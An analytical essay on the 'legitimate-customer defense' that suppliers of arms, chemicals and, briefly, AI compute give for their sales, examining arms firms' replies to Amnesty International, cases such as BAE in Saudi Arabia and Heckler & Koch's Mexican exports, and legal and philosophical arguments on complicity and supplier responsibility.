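# The legitimate-customer defense for suppliers of dangerous goods, from arms to AI compute

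## What does a supplier claim when it says it sells only to legitimate customers?

The legitimate-customer defense is the claim that a seller who supplies only lawful, licensed and reputable buyers has no further responsibility for what they do with the goods. Sellers of weapons, toxic chemicals, surveillance software and some medicines have relied on it. "Defense" here means any justification a seller gives when held to account, whether in court, in newspapers, at shareholders' meetings or in letters to campaign groups. The defense matters most for goods that are lawful to trade but dangerous to use, because sellers of harmless goods have little to justify and sellers of banned goods have no lawful customers.

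### The argument, written out

The British arms manufacturer BAE Systems put the claim in five words, "We trade with legitimate governments", in a reply that appears in Amnesty International's *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019), a survey of arms makers' human rights policies. A sentence that short leaves most of the reasoning unspoken. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. The buyer is lawful, licensed and reputable.
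2. A seller may presume that such a buyer will act properly with the goods.
3. If the buyer does not act properly, the fault lies with the buyer, or with the regulator that approved it.
4. So the seller owes nothing more.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that a seller can support with documents. Premise 2 is a presumption, a rule about what the seller may assume unless there is evidence to the contrary. Premise 3 assigns the fault. Its reference to the regulator is especially important in the arms trade, where governments license exports. IPIS, a research institute in Antwerp, observes that because states must assess the impact of a transfer before they grant a license, the accountability of the companies has largely escaped notice. E-International Relations' *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers* accuses arms companies of using the state's standing to present themselves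 as ethical, then claiming to be "just a business" when their own political responsibility is discussed.

The conclusion follows from premise 3 only if the buyer and seller cannot both be at fault, and none of the premises establishes that. Shared fault of this kind is usually called complicity, which means responsibility for contributing, knowingly or culpably, to a wrong that someone else commits. Lepora and Robert Goodin count people who carry out a wrong together as full partners in it, which is more than complicity. They count someone whose involvement has no causal effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, as less than complicit. A supplier whose goods help a buyer do wrong falls between these cases, and its degree of complicity depends on how close, how reversible and how frequent its contribution was.

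The buyer's free choice may not clear the seller, even if it breaks the causal connection between the sale and the harm. The legal theorist Sanford Kadish, following H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, held that nothing outside a person causes that person's fully voluntary act, so a helper can only influence it. He used this point to explain why the law needs complicity as a separate ground for holding helpers liable. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, rejects Kadish's view of voluntary acts with a pair of cases. In one, a man asks a friend to kill his enemy and estimates a 60 percent chance of success. In the other, he builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. Bazargan-Forward sees no difference in the man's responsibility between the two.

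The ordinary seller lacks the culpable state of mind that the man has in both cases. Lawyers disagree about what that state must be. In a 1938 case, the American judge Learned Hand required that the helper want the crime to succeed. Others think it is enough that the helper knows the help will enable the crime, and a third group would vary the standard with the crime. Premise 2 matters here because a seller who may reasonably presume good conduct does not know of any wrong it is contributing to, and so is not complicit under Hand's test or the knowledge test. If the seller learns of abuse by a reputable buyer and ships another batch, it is still not complicit under Hand's test but may be under the knowledge test.

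### "Legitimate" and "discharged"

The word "legitimate" covers three different qualities of a buyer. Legal status means that the buyer exists in law, as a registered company or a recognized government. Official permission means that an authority has allowed the buyer to hold the goods, or has allowed the particular sale, usually for a stated purpose. Good character means that the buyer has behaved well and has the habits and internal controls to keep doing so. A buyer can easily have one of these without the others. A shell company registered last week has only legal status. A factory can hold a valid permit despite a string of safety fines, and a well-run laboratory can lack one because it forgot to renew.

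Premise 2 is a prediction about conduct, and good character bears on it most directly. Registration mainly shows that the customer is a legal entity that can be sued. A permit shows that an official found an application acceptable under the rules at the time, and its value as evidence depends on what the official checked and how long ago. Only status and permission come with certificates, so a seller can easily prove those and leave its audience to infer good character. The word "legitimate" can also describe interests, as in the preamble to *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), the main international agreement on sales of conventional weapons, which recognizes the "legitimate" political, security, economic and commercial interests of states. A government can have a legitimate interest, in this sense, in buying aircraft even if it has a terrible record of using them.

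The argument's conclusion is equally ambiguous. A seller that says it has discharged its responsibility may mean that no court can hold it liable or that nobody can fairly blame it. It may also mean that it has no continuing duty, so it need not find out what happened to the goods and has no reason to refuse the next order. A seller can be safe from the courts and still deserve blame, for instance if it deliberately avoided asking an awkward question that the law did not require it to ask. It can also be blameless for a shipment it sent in good faith last year but have a duty to stop this year's because of what it has since learned.

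Arms firms and their critics often overlook this last distinction when they argue. A firm that points to its export licenses is addressing its liability, while Amnesty International is mostly asking about the firm's continuing duties. Amnesty relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should address harms directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it neither caused nor contributed to them. One can reject that standard as too demanding, but a firm does not meet it just by holding an export license.

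### Three routes to harm

In export control, the end user is whoever finally holds the goods, and the end use is what the end user does with them. Goods can do harm because they reach the wrong end user, because the right end user puts them to a wrong end use, or because the right end user puts them to the end use everyone intended.

- **Diversion:** the goods pass from the approved buyer to someone who was not approved.
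- **Misuse by the approved buyer:** the buyer whom the seller vetted uses the goods wrongly.
- **Harm from intended use:** the buyer does with the goods exactly what it bought them for, and that activity causes or risks the harm.

Specialists often use "diversion" more broadly. Wood (2020), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the treaty does not define the word. Control Arms (2020) says it is generally understood as a transfer from an authorized holder to an unauthorized one, but reads the treaty's preamble as also covering an owner who uses the goods for an unauthorized purpose. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* argues for that wider reading. In its examples, the end user stays the same but the end use changes, as when a state buys arms for domestic security and uses them in a foreign war, or buys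 them for training and uses them in live security operations. One word may be enough for a treaty that aims to stop both, but when judging sellers it is better to call unauthorized use by an authorized owner "misuse", because checking a customer's credentials does much more against one than against the other.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler sells drums of a toxic chemical to a licensed pesticide factory. Before the first delivery, it checks the company's registration and permit, visits the site, calls two other suppliers, and gets a signed statement of what the chemical is for.

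These checks are well suited to preventing diversion. They expose the front company with a rented mailbox, and they let the wholesaler learn how many drums a plant of that size can use in a month, so that an order for three times as many stands out. But a warehouse worker can still sell drums on the side, and the approved buyer may even be the one diverting the goods. Project Ploughshares cites American media reports that a Yemeni militia, the Giants Brigade, received American-made armored vehicles originally exported to the United Arab Emirates, a buyer whose identity no vetting would have called into question.

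Now suppose the factory keeps every drum but tips the residue into a river to save money. The wholesaler's file might have contained a warning, such as an old fine or a supplier who hesitated on the phone, or it might have contained none, because the factory had never dumped waste before its new manager arrived. Vetting before the sale can only check some of a customer's past conduct. To catch this kind of harm, the wholesaler would have to keep checking after delivery and be willing to stop supplying, a continuing duty that suppliers deny when they use this defense.

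Finally, suppose that the factory makes the pesticide named on its permit, by the approved method, and farmers spray it as the label directs, but it seeps into the groundwater and people fall ill. The buyer is who it claimed to be and did what it promised, so premise 2 is satisfied, and premise 3, which is about who is to blame when the buyer misbehaves, does not apply. Careful vetting may count against the wholesaler, because it shows that the wholesaler knew exactly what the chemical was for. If the danger of the pesticide was also known, the wholesaler cannot plead ignorance of either the use or the danger.

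That does not make the wholesaler guilty. A seller is complicit only if it contributes to a wrong, and making the pesticide may not be wrong, either because the crops are worth the risk or because nobody could have foreseen the seepage. These arguments are about the pesticide, and the factory's good standing supports them only to the extent that the authority that issued the permit weighed the same risks and weighed them well.

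### Two excuses that often accompany the defense

Sellers often add that someone else would have made the sale. The philosopher Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that the sale is permissible because it leaves the victims no worse off than they would otherwise have been. He finds it in defenses of arms sales to apartheid South Africa and in a 2014 remark by Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, that Hong Kong's police could have bought their tear gas from the United States. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute that considers the argument flawed, the Trump administration used it in 2019 when lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

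The inconsequence argument does not depend on the buyer's merits. It applies equally to a customer everyone agrees is a tyrant, and it fails even for a respectable customer if no other seller exists. It therefore needs its own answers. Christensen points out that an extra seller can push prices down, which lets the buyer afford more weapons. He also distinguishes what turns out to be true from what the seller had reason to believe. An exporter who sells weapons despite evidence that nobody else will supply them acts wrongly on that evidence, even if a rival supplier later comes to light. His main reply is that a sale can inflict what he calls expressed harms. These depend on what the act of selling expresses, and they add to the victims' injuries instead of replacing those another seller would have caused.

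The other excuse is that the product is a neutral tool and only its use can be wrong. NVIDIA (2024) came close to this when it described its products as "general purpose platforms". A reader of a philosophy website asked whether this excuse for arms dealing could also cover drug dealing. Segal (2008) replied that it looked like a bad argument even for arms, because the dealer has no guarantee that the weapons won't be used for illegitimate killing, and they often are. On its own, that reply would also count against selling kitchen knives, since the seller has no guarantee there either. Christensen draws a better distinction. Weapons are "other-affecting products", which people buy to affect somebody else, unlike a pizza or a novel, which they buy for its effect on themselves.

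The excuse that a product is a neutral tool is also hard to reconcile with the legitimate-customer defense. If the product were neutral, it would hardly matter who bought it, and vetting buyers would waste money. A seller that takes pride in choosing its customers has already accepted that its goods are dangerous in some hands and that it is partly its job to decide who gets them.

### Why the question reaches AI

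Compute, in the AI industry, means the chips and data-center capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Its suppliers include Nvidia, which designs many of the chips, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which rent out data centers that hold such chips. Their customers include the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop the most capable models. Google is both a supplier and a major developer. People who study arms sales have started to look at technology firms too. Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law Addressing Compliance Gaps* (2026) lists Big Tech among its issues, beside corporate due diligence in the arms sector. Compute can do harm by any of the three routes. Smugglers can carry chips to buyers whom export rules exclude, and a lab can break the terms on which it rents its servers. But a lab that uses a data center to train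 a more powerful model is doing what its supplier expects and charges for. If that training is dangerous, the supplier is in the same position as the wholesaler whose customer made the pesticide it said it would make.

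## How do arms firms use the defense?

Arms firms usually state only one premise of the argument, and which one depends on the question. In 2018 Amnesty International asked many firms the same questions, and it later printed several firms' objections to its findings.

### Twelve questions and eight replies

In September and October 2018, Amnesty International wrote to the chief executives of 22 arms companies. It chose the nine largest in a ranking by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, then added leading firms from other countries and some smaller makers of armored vehicles and small arms. Most of the 22 were American or Western European, and the rest included Brazilian, Chinese, Israeli, Russian and Serbian firms.

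Each letter contained twelve questions. Some were about policy, such as whether the firm's human rights checks covered customers' misuse of its products and which manager was in charge of those checks. Others were requests for evidence, such as whether the firm assessed customers at war independently of the government's licensing decision and what sources it used. The most important for this section was whether the firm had ever stopped supplying a customer because of its own analysis, when no law or embargo required it to. A firm that had done so would have acted on a duty that the legitimate-customer defense denies.

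Eight firms replied: Airbus, BAE Systems, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Rolls-Royce, Saab and Thales. The fourteen that did not reply included Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Heckler & Koch and the Russian exporter Rosoboronexport. None of the eight tried to answer the twelve questions or gave an example of applying its policy to an actual export. Most sent a short letter about their commitment to human rights and how strictly their industry is regulated. Thales and Leonardo sent longer replies, and Raytheon referred Amnesty to a letter it had sent the year before.

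That November, Amnesty went back to the eight firms with a narrower question. It asked whether they would stop supplying an army or police force that kept using their equipment for serious abuses after every attempt to reduce the risk had failed, whatever the licensing authorities thought. Saab, Thales and BAE Systems responded, but none gave a plain yes or no.

The replies are weak evidence of what the firms do. Firms have reasons to be guarded with a campaign group that accuses them of contributing to atrocities, and one of them may have quietly turned a customer away and be unable to talk about it. Amnesty also acknowledges that it could not measure how well the firms' policies worked in practice. The replies are better evidence of which justifications the firms think sufficient, since each firm chose what to put forward.

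### Which premise each firm relied on

BAE Systems' remark about trading with "legitimate governments" concerns the buyer's standing, which is premise 1. The company added that it complied with export controls and had its own trading principles. *BAE Systems responds to allegations linking its products to war crimes* (Matheson, 2018) gave much the same answer on the company's behalf that September. Airbus wrote that it monitored changes in the law to avoid breaching sanctions. Leonardo, an Italian manufacturer of helicopters and military electronics, described its checks in the most detail. Before a sale in what it calls "sensitive countries", it looks at the customer's entity type, ownership and reputation, and whether the customer is on any blacklist.

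The value of such checks depends on where a firm applies them. Leonardo applied additional checks to a list of sensitive countries that included Yemen but neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates, which had led a military coalition bombing Yemen since 2015. Amnesty asked Leonardo why it had left out the two countries but had received no answer by the time it published. Leonardo did object to the suggestion that it merely followed licensing law, saying that some of its checks went beyond what the law required.

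No firm openly defended premise 2, the presumption that a reputable buyer will behave properly. Saab came closest when it wrote that countries have a right and an obligation to protect their citizens and borders. That claim is about countries in general and is no reason to expect good conduct from a particular air force.

Most of the firms relied on the part of premise 3 that puts responsibility on the regulator. Lockheed Martin wrote that the US executive branch and Congress approve arms exports to ensure that they support American national security and foreign policy. Raytheon wrote that the State Department, the Defense Department and Congress consider human rights and international law when they review exports. If officials mainly ask whether a sale serves American policy, as Lockheed Martin's account suggests, their approval is poor evidence of how the buyer will behave.

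Rolls-Royce made a broader claim, though not in reply to the survey. When the *New Statesman* asked about exports to the Philippines, a spokesperson said that choosing acceptable markets was a function of governments, "not of individual companies". On that view, the firm does not have to judge its customers itself. BAE Systems made a similar argument in 2019, after Amnesty concluded that arms firms were outsourcing their responsibility to states. BAE called the conclusion "false and misleading", and argued that governments had reserved the final decision on exports for themselves and that a company's role was to comply.

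Governments disagreed about the buyer in this case. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland had stopped or heavily restricted licenses for arms to the Saudi-led coalition on human rights grounds, while Britain and the United States kept granting them. Britain and Germany reached different decisions about the same air force, which was using goods from both countries in the same war. Whether a firm gets a license therefore depends on the government as well as the customer.

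Arms firms do not always leave export decisions to governments. After Germany suspended arms sales to Saudi Arabia over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Tom Enders, then chief executive of Airbus, complained of German "moral superelevation". Leonardo's chief executive, Alessandro Profumo, called the suspension an impediment to a European defense system. Companies are entitled to argue with governments, but a firm that presses for a license has some part in the decision and cannot fairly describe it as entirely the government's judgment.

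Thales, the French defense group, told Amnesty that after delivery it has "no control at all" over how a customer uses its technology. It said that it cannot recall a product or disable it remotely, and that the customer would regard any attempt to do so as a breach of sovereignty. This argument is convincing for ammunition but much less so for combat aircraft, which need constant support from their manufacturers. A 2007 agreement to supply Saudi Arabia with 72 Typhoon jets, with BAE Systems as lead contractor, included training, spare parts and technical staff and was to run for 11 years. *Arms supplier BAE denies it has any responsibility to investigate Yemen atrocities* (Merat, 2019) reports that BAE had 6,300 staff in Saudi Arabia who trained pilots and maintained aircraft around the clock. These staff could not choose the pilots' targets, but BAE could have ended its support by withdrawing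 them.

Saab conceded this point in its answer to the follow-up questions. It wrote that arms exports create a long-term mutual dependency, which brings a risk of misuse but also gives the supplier leverage to change how the customer behaves. It gave no example of using that leverage.

### BAE Systems and Saudi Arabia

Campaigners buy shares in BAE Systems so that they can attend its annual meeting, where the company has had to defend its Saudi business. About 30 came in 2016, according to The Independent's *Britain's biggest arms dealer tells peace activists selling weapons 'encourages peace'*. The chairman, Sir Roger Carr, told them that the Saudis were crucial allies and appropriate customers. "We are not here to judge the way that other governments work," he said, adding that the company would stop when it was told to.

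Calling a customer appropriate is a judgment about that customer. Carr could reply that he was only repeating the British government's judgment, but then his defense would depend on how much the government knew about what happened to the weapons. At BAE Systems' annual meeting in May 2019, shareholders asked him about evidence that aircraft and bombs the company supplied had struck schools, hospitals and markets in Yemen. Carr said the company looked to the government, which could investigate and demand answers.

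Merat found that the government was not checking for misuse after export. In 2018 Mark Lancaster, a defense minister, had told Parliament in writing that his ministry did not investigate alleged violations of the laws of war in Yemen, and that the Saudi-led coalition was best placed to do so. The coalition's investigators were 20 of its own officers, and they almost never found it responsible for civilian deaths. Officials did review exports before licensing them, but Carr's answer concerned what happened afterward, when the seller relied on the government to find out about misuse and the government relied on the buyer to investigate itself.

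BAE Systems' own rules were more demanding than its chairman's answers. Its Product Trading Policy, as Amnesty described it in 2019, required staff to assess the product, the end user and the country of sale. They had to consider whether the end use could "reasonably be expected to violate civil liberties or human rights", and whether there was a foreseeable risk that the goods would reach an unapproved user or serve an unauthorized purpose. Riskier deals needed approval from more senior managers, up to the chief executive. Staff cannot answer those questions honestly without judging how other governments work.

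BAE Systems' conclusions about Saudi Arabia are not public. When Amnesty raised the Saudi trade, the company replied that the British government approved and oversaw it. At the 2019 meeting, a shareholder asked whether the company would refuse to sell weapons that it believed might be used against civilians. A manager from its export control department answered that it had a responsible trading policy.

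The company's more recent publications disclose less about these checks. The public summary of BAE Systems' *Product Trading Policy* (2026), dated July 2026, lists two requirements, that staff evaluate "responsible trading risks" and that they report relevant matters in regular management reviews. It omits the questions from 2019, though the full policy may still contain them. BAE Systems' *Human Rights Statement 2026* (2026) mentions internal controls on what the company sells and to whom, and the requirement that governments authorize exports of controlled goods. But its commitment to respect human rights covers only activities under the group's "full, direct control", which excludes a customer's air strikes, however much the company knows about them.

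The same statement describes closer scrutiny of BAE Systems' suppliers. Staff may check a prospective supplier for forced labor, child labor and harassment, and they continue to monitor suppliers after approving them. The statement describes no similar monitoring of the people who receive the weapons. It promises general checks on third parties, listing suppliers, advisers, joint venture partners and acquisition targets. Customers could be included only under "other third party".

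### The bomb at Faj Attan

On 25 August 2017, a bomb hit a cluster of houses in Faj Attan, a residential district of Sana'a, Yemen. The strike killed 16 civilians and injured 17. Six children aged two to ten died with their parents, and a five-year-old girl was the family's only survivor. Amnesty analyzed a fragment from the site, which came from a Paveway precision-guided bomb, and traced it to a Raytheon plant in Tucson, Arizona.

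In December 2017 Amnesty asked Raytheon what it had done to investigate the strike and what checks it had in place. Timothy Schultz, the company's vice president for ethics and business conduct, replied that Raytheon did not provide information on its products, customers or operations, citing legal constraints and "customer relations issues". He also described the government's review of exports. When the survey arrived the following year, Raytheon referred Amnesty to this letter.

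Amnesty attributes the strike to the Saudi-led coalition, and Raytheon openly sold guided bombs to Saudi Arabia with American approval, so nothing in the case suggests diversion. If the strike was unlawful, as Amnesty believes it may have been, an approved buyer misused the weapon, and the question is whether Raytheon could still presume good conduct.

By then Raytheon had reasons for doubt. In August 2016 a Paveway-guided bomb, made by either Raytheon or Lockheed Martin, had hit a working hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 11 people. The next month a Raytheon Paveway struck a drilling site for a water well, killing at least 31 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch. A UN panel of experts then described nine strikes with British- and American-made Paveways, in which 84 civilians died. Raytheon may have delivered the Faj Attan bomb before any of these events, but the reports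 are relevant to each later delivery. In May 2017, three months before the Faj Attan strike, Raytheon had set up a Saudi subsidiary and signed a memorandum with the Saudi government about building up the kingdom's defense capabilities.

The government review that Schultz described takes place before export, so it could not show what Raytheon did after learning where the bomb had landed. A manufacturer can hardly find out why a pilot chose a target, and the legal constraints may have been real. But Amnesty had also asked about Raytheon's own procedures. If the company had any beyond complying with the law, it could have described them without discussing any customer.

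### Heckler & Koch's Mexican rifles

The German gunmaker Heckler & Koch had valid export licenses and was selling to a national government when its guns reached police forces that Germany had meant to exclude. From 2005 it supplied assault rifles and submachine guns to a branch of Mexico's defense ministry, which resold them to Mexican states for their police. Because Germany's foreign office expected human rights violations in some of those states, the company had to submit end-use certificates, which are official Mexican declarations of where the guns would go. Such certificates usually name a country, but these named individual states and left out the ones that worried the foreign office.

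The certificates were false. BGH (2021), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, records that Mexican officials issued them at the prompting of people working for the company, regardless of where the guns were really going. In January 2007, a team leader and a sales agent planned to tell the Mexican side which states to name. Between May 2006 and June 2009, weapons and parts worth €3,730,044 went to states that had been deliberately left off the certificates. According to BGH (2024), a later judgment in the same case, the company exported 1,000 rifles in May 2006 alone, and 928 of them ended up in two states about which the foreign office had concerns.

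In February 2019 a court in Stuttgart convicted two former employees over exports made under fraudulently obtained licenses. The head of sales and a clerk who had assisted received suspended sentences of 22 months and 17 months, and the other defendants were acquitted. The court also confiscated the €3,730,044 in proceeds from the company. On 30 March 2021 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the two employees' appeals and upheld most of the confiscation. It upheld the confiscation of the remaining €690,699 on 19 March 2024. Under its ruling, a company can lose such proceeds even if its directors acted in good faith, and it cannot deduct its costs.

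The prosecutors argued that the exports also broke the War Weapons Control Act, which punishes exports of such arms without a license. The BGH disagreed, holding that a license obtained with a false certificate still counted as a license under that act. These licenses named only Mexico as the final destination. The list of states had been a condition for obtaining them but was not part of their text, so sending a rifle to an excluded state did not breach them. ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), a statement by a human rights legal organization, took this as proof that German arms export controls had "deadly gaps".

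The case is a warning about premise 3. German officials relied on the certificates, and the seller's people had helped decide what the buyer would write in them. If Heckler & Koch had cited its licenses in its defense, it would have been relying partly on information its own people had shaped. Most exporters do not deceive their regulators like this, but every licensing authority depends partly on what the exporter and the customer tell it.

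Heckler & Koch has since adopted a much stricter rule, the "Green Country Strategy", which it describes as a "self-imposed filter". It concentrates its sales on members of NATO and the European Union and on four countries it treats as equivalent: Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. It decides case by case whether to supply other countries that the German government classes as partners, such as South Korea and Ukraine.

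Heckler & Koch's filter is the strictest form of the legitimate-customer defense. It would keep Mexico off the basic list, so the company would not need to find out which Mexican police forces could be trusted. A firm that thought a license was enough to justify a sale would not need its own filter, so by adopting one, Heckler & Koch accepts that some sales may be wrong for it to make even if a government would allow them. But the filter sorts countries by their alliances, which do not show how a particular force in an approved country will use its rifles.

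### How newer firms choose their customers

Younger companies selling drones and military software disagree about how much to leave to the state. Sifted, which covers European startups, asked several of them how they choose customer countries. Agris Kipurs, who founded the Latvian firm Origin Robotics, said he focuses on Europe but will sell to anyone for whom he can get an export license. He does not think he is more competent than Latvia's foreign ministry. Kipurs takes the same position as Rolls-Royce but gives a reason for it, which is that officials know more about other countries than a company founder does. That is a good reason to defer to officials on the questions they actually examine.

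Helsing, a German company that develops military AI, makes more of the decision itself. It told Sifted that its customers are primarily NATO members and allied countries, including Ukraine. It starts from an independent index of democracy, and for countries that are not clear-cut democracies, its management decides after taking outside advice and consulting employees. Helsing says on its website that its internal ethics processes must be transparent and standardized so that people can hold it to account for past decisions. The page does not include the guidelines, which makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to account.

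Michael Putz, the founder of the Austrian firm Blackshark, said his company had found that selling only to democracies "breaks down in practice". Its three-dimensional maps are useful for disaster response, often in countries that are not democracies, so an ethics council considers each case. Another founder, who spoke anonymously, described a simpler method in which the company rules out China, North Korea and Iran, checks the certificates and tariffs, and then asks which existing customers the sale would annoy. That last test protects the company's other business and has little to do with how the new customer will use the product.

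The war in Gaza is a hard case for any rule based on alliances or democracy. Meredith Veit, a researcher at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, told Sifted that several governments still treated Israel as a friendly country despite grave allegations about its strikes in Gaza. Kipurs's rule would permit a sale to Israel whenever his government granted a license. A democracy index wouldn't help much either, because it rates how a country governs itself, and the allegations are about how Israel fights. Jack Wang, a partner at the Berlin investment firm Project A, said that many European defense startups were debating whether to sell to countries in the Middle East, including Israel. His own reason for not regarding Israel as a target market was commercial, since its defense technology is generally more advanced than Europe's.

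Several people who spoke to Sifted doubted that a seller can do much after delivery. One founder said that some companies write permitted uses into their contracts, but that enforcing them can be nearly impossible because nobody can easily track individual bullets on a battlefield. The founder said it comes back to "whether we trust the institution itself". This is premise 2, stated more frankly than in any of the large firms' letters to Amnesty. To decide whom to trust, the founder's company uses research on a country's courts, its police and its military's respect for the laws of war. It also tries to judge where the country's politics are heading, because a contract may last ten years and outlast the government that signed it.

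## Why might a lawful and reputable buyer reduce the seller's responsibility?

It can be reasonable to trust the institution that buys the goods, as that founder does, and there are better arguments for doing so than most of the arms firms' letters contain. They concern the buyer's free choice, the division of labor among sellers, buyers and regulators, the authority of elected governments, and the harm a seller does by turning away honest customers. American courts have accepted versions of several of these arguments, though usually on narrower grounds than sellers would like.

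### The buyer's own choice

Hart and Honoré, whom Kadish followed, set out the argument from free choice in *Causation in the Law* (1959). The book studies how judges and ordinary speakers decide what caused what. In one example, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. He has burned down the forest if a breeze spreads the flames, but if they are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned it down. Hart and Honoré concluded that a free, deliberate and informed act intended to cause the harm breaks the causal link to what other people did earlier.

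A seller has a serious defense when the buyer makes its own decisions. An air force that decides to bomb a hospital acts on its own intelligence and for its own reasons, and blaming the manufacturer can seem to ignore the pilot's ability to choose. Thales' point that it has no control after delivery draws much of its appeal from this idea. If everyone had to answer for whatever free adults later did with their help, a driving instructor would share the blame when a former pupil drove a getaway car.

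However, the principle applies only when the buyer intends the harm, so it protects a seller more when the customer does harm deliberately than when the customer does it by mistake. A pilot who mistakes a hospital for a barracks has not freely chosen to hit a hospital. The pesticide factory in the earlier example did not choose to poison the groundwater either, so under this principle its decision to make pesticide does not reduce the wholesaler's responsibility for the illness that followed.

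Someone who had a duty to guard against a deliberate wrong can still be responsible when another person commits it. In *Stansbie v. Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole jewelry. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives the general rule in section 449. If conduct is careless because another person is likely to act in a certain way, that person's act does not excuse the conduct, even if the act is a crime.

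Dangerous goods fit this exception closely. Sellers vet customers because some would misuse the goods, and that risk is what makes it careless to sell without vetting. But the exception requires that misuse be likely, and the mere possibility that a customer will misuse the goods is not enough. A seller whose customer has a clean record can still argue that it had no particular reason to foresee the misuse. It loses that argument if it keeps delivering after receiving credible reports of misuse.

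### Relying on others to do their part

German criminal lawyers recognize a "principle of trust", under which people who take proper care may assume that others will too, unless there are signs that they won't. For example, a motorist with a green light may drive on without checking that every car on the side road has stopped, and a surgeon may leave the anesthetic to the anesthetist.

Sellers can use the same argument, as Kipurs did when he deferred to Latvia's foreign ministry. A buyer also knows its own staff and plans better than a seller does. An inspector who has seen forty pesticide plants can judge whether a plant's drains are safe much better than the chemical wholesaler can. If the wholesaler had to repeat the inspection, it would spend money on a less reliable result. The duplication might also make everyone less careful, since each party could assume that another had caught the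 problem.

But a seller can reasonably rely on someone else to do a job only if they are doing it. A driver with a green light still has to brake on seeing a truck run the red. BAE Systems looked to the British government to investigate misuse in Yemen when the government was not doing so. Sometimes the seller also knows the most about the risks. A manufacturer may discover a hazard in a new product before any inspector has heard of it, and may have technicians working on the customer's bases every day. If people should do the jobs they are best placed to do, such a seller should do more than one that only delivers the goods.

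### Deferring to elected governments

Suppose an elected parliament votes for a war, and the company that makes the air force's missiles stops deliveries because its directors think the war is unjust. Even people who oppose the war might be uneasy about that. Voters can remove a government but not a board of directors, and if a few firms make most of a country's weapons, their directors could end up deciding its defense policy. On this view, a firm that defers to the government is properly restraining its own power. This is the most sympathetic reading of Rolls-Royce's remark that choosing acceptable markets is a function of governments.

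The argument is strongest when the buyer is the firm's own elected government, especially if nobody could quickly replace the firm as a supplier. It is much weaker for exports. An export license permits a sale but does not order one, so a firm that declines the sale has not overruled anybody. The government can look for another supplier or offer the firm better terms. When the US government needs goods for its own defense, it can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies put its orders first. Because governments have lawful ways to insist, a firm with doubts can wait until its government uses them.

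If a foreign buyer has no democratic authority, the argument depends entirely on what the seller's own government wants, which can be hard to tell. According to Associated Press' *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026), Republican and Democratic administrations both encouraged the American technology companies that helped build China's surveillance state. But the State Department and Congress also condemned China's persecution of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). A company that sold surveillance equipment to the Chinese police could have cited elected officials in support of the sale, but not in support of using the equipment to track down Falun Gong believers.

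### The cost of turning honest buyers away

A seller does harm when it refuses a customer on a false suspicion, and this could happen often, because even a fairly accurate check flags mostly honest customers when misuse is rare. Suppose a chemical supplier has 10,000 customers, 10 of whom intend to misuse its goods, and it adopts a check that flags 90 percent of the dishonest customers and 5 percent of the honest ones. The check will flag 9 dishonest customers and about 500 honest ones. If the supplier refuses them all, it turns away about 55 honest buyers for each dishonest one, and one dishonest buyer still gets through. A permit that every supplier accepts spares honest buyers from having to prove their innocence to each supplier.

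Some lawful and reputable buyers need the goods badly. In the mid-2000s, Iraq's health ministry was buying medicine while under the control of a militia that attacked Americans, according to victims who later sued the ministry's suppliers. A drug company that refused to deal with the ministry might have kept medicine from patients who had nothing to do with the attacks. Fear of lawsuits can also make companies refuse too readily. Chamber of Commerce (2022) argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that "legitimate companies" increasingly faced unjustified lawsuits under the Anti-Terrorism Act. InterAction, an alliance of aid organizations, filed a joint brief in the same case with the Charity & Security Network.

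The trade-off between refusing honest buyers and preventing harm depends on the goods and on how severe the harm could be. Few air forces buy Typhoon jets, so the manufacturer can investigate each customer instead of relying on a crude filter. Losing 55 sales of weedkiller is easy to justify if it prevents a massacre, but hard to justify if it prevents one act of vandalism. The supplier also doesn't have to refuse everyone it flags. It can ask them questions, cap their orders, or deliver in installments and check on them between deliveries. These steps burden honest buyers little, so the risk of false refusals doesn't excuse a seller that fails to check its customers.

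### Warning a purchaser who already knows

American product law has a rule that resembles the argument from division of labor. Under section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the supplier of a dangerous product is liable for injuries from its expected use if the supplier knows or has reason to know of the danger, has no reason to believe that the users will realize it, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. Often the supplier never meets the users, because it sells to an employer whose workers handle the product. In that situation, comment n, an explanatory note to the section, lets the supplier warn the purchaser instead if it can reasonably rely on the purchaser to pass the warning on. Courts have extended the rule to purchasers who already know of the danger.

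Informing the purchaser is not always enough. It depends on how serious the danger is, how trustworthy the purchaser is known to be, and how hard it would be to warn the users directly. A supplier cannot rely on a customer it knows to be careless, and it has to do more itself when the product is more dangerous.

In *Goodbar v. Whitehead Bros.* (1984), a federal court in Virginia applied the rule and ruled for companies that had sold silica sand to a foundry. The foundry's workers had developed silicosis, a lung disease, from breathing the dust. The foundry had known about the danger for decades, and only it could train the workers and make them wear masks. The sand came in bulk, so there were no bags to print a warning on.

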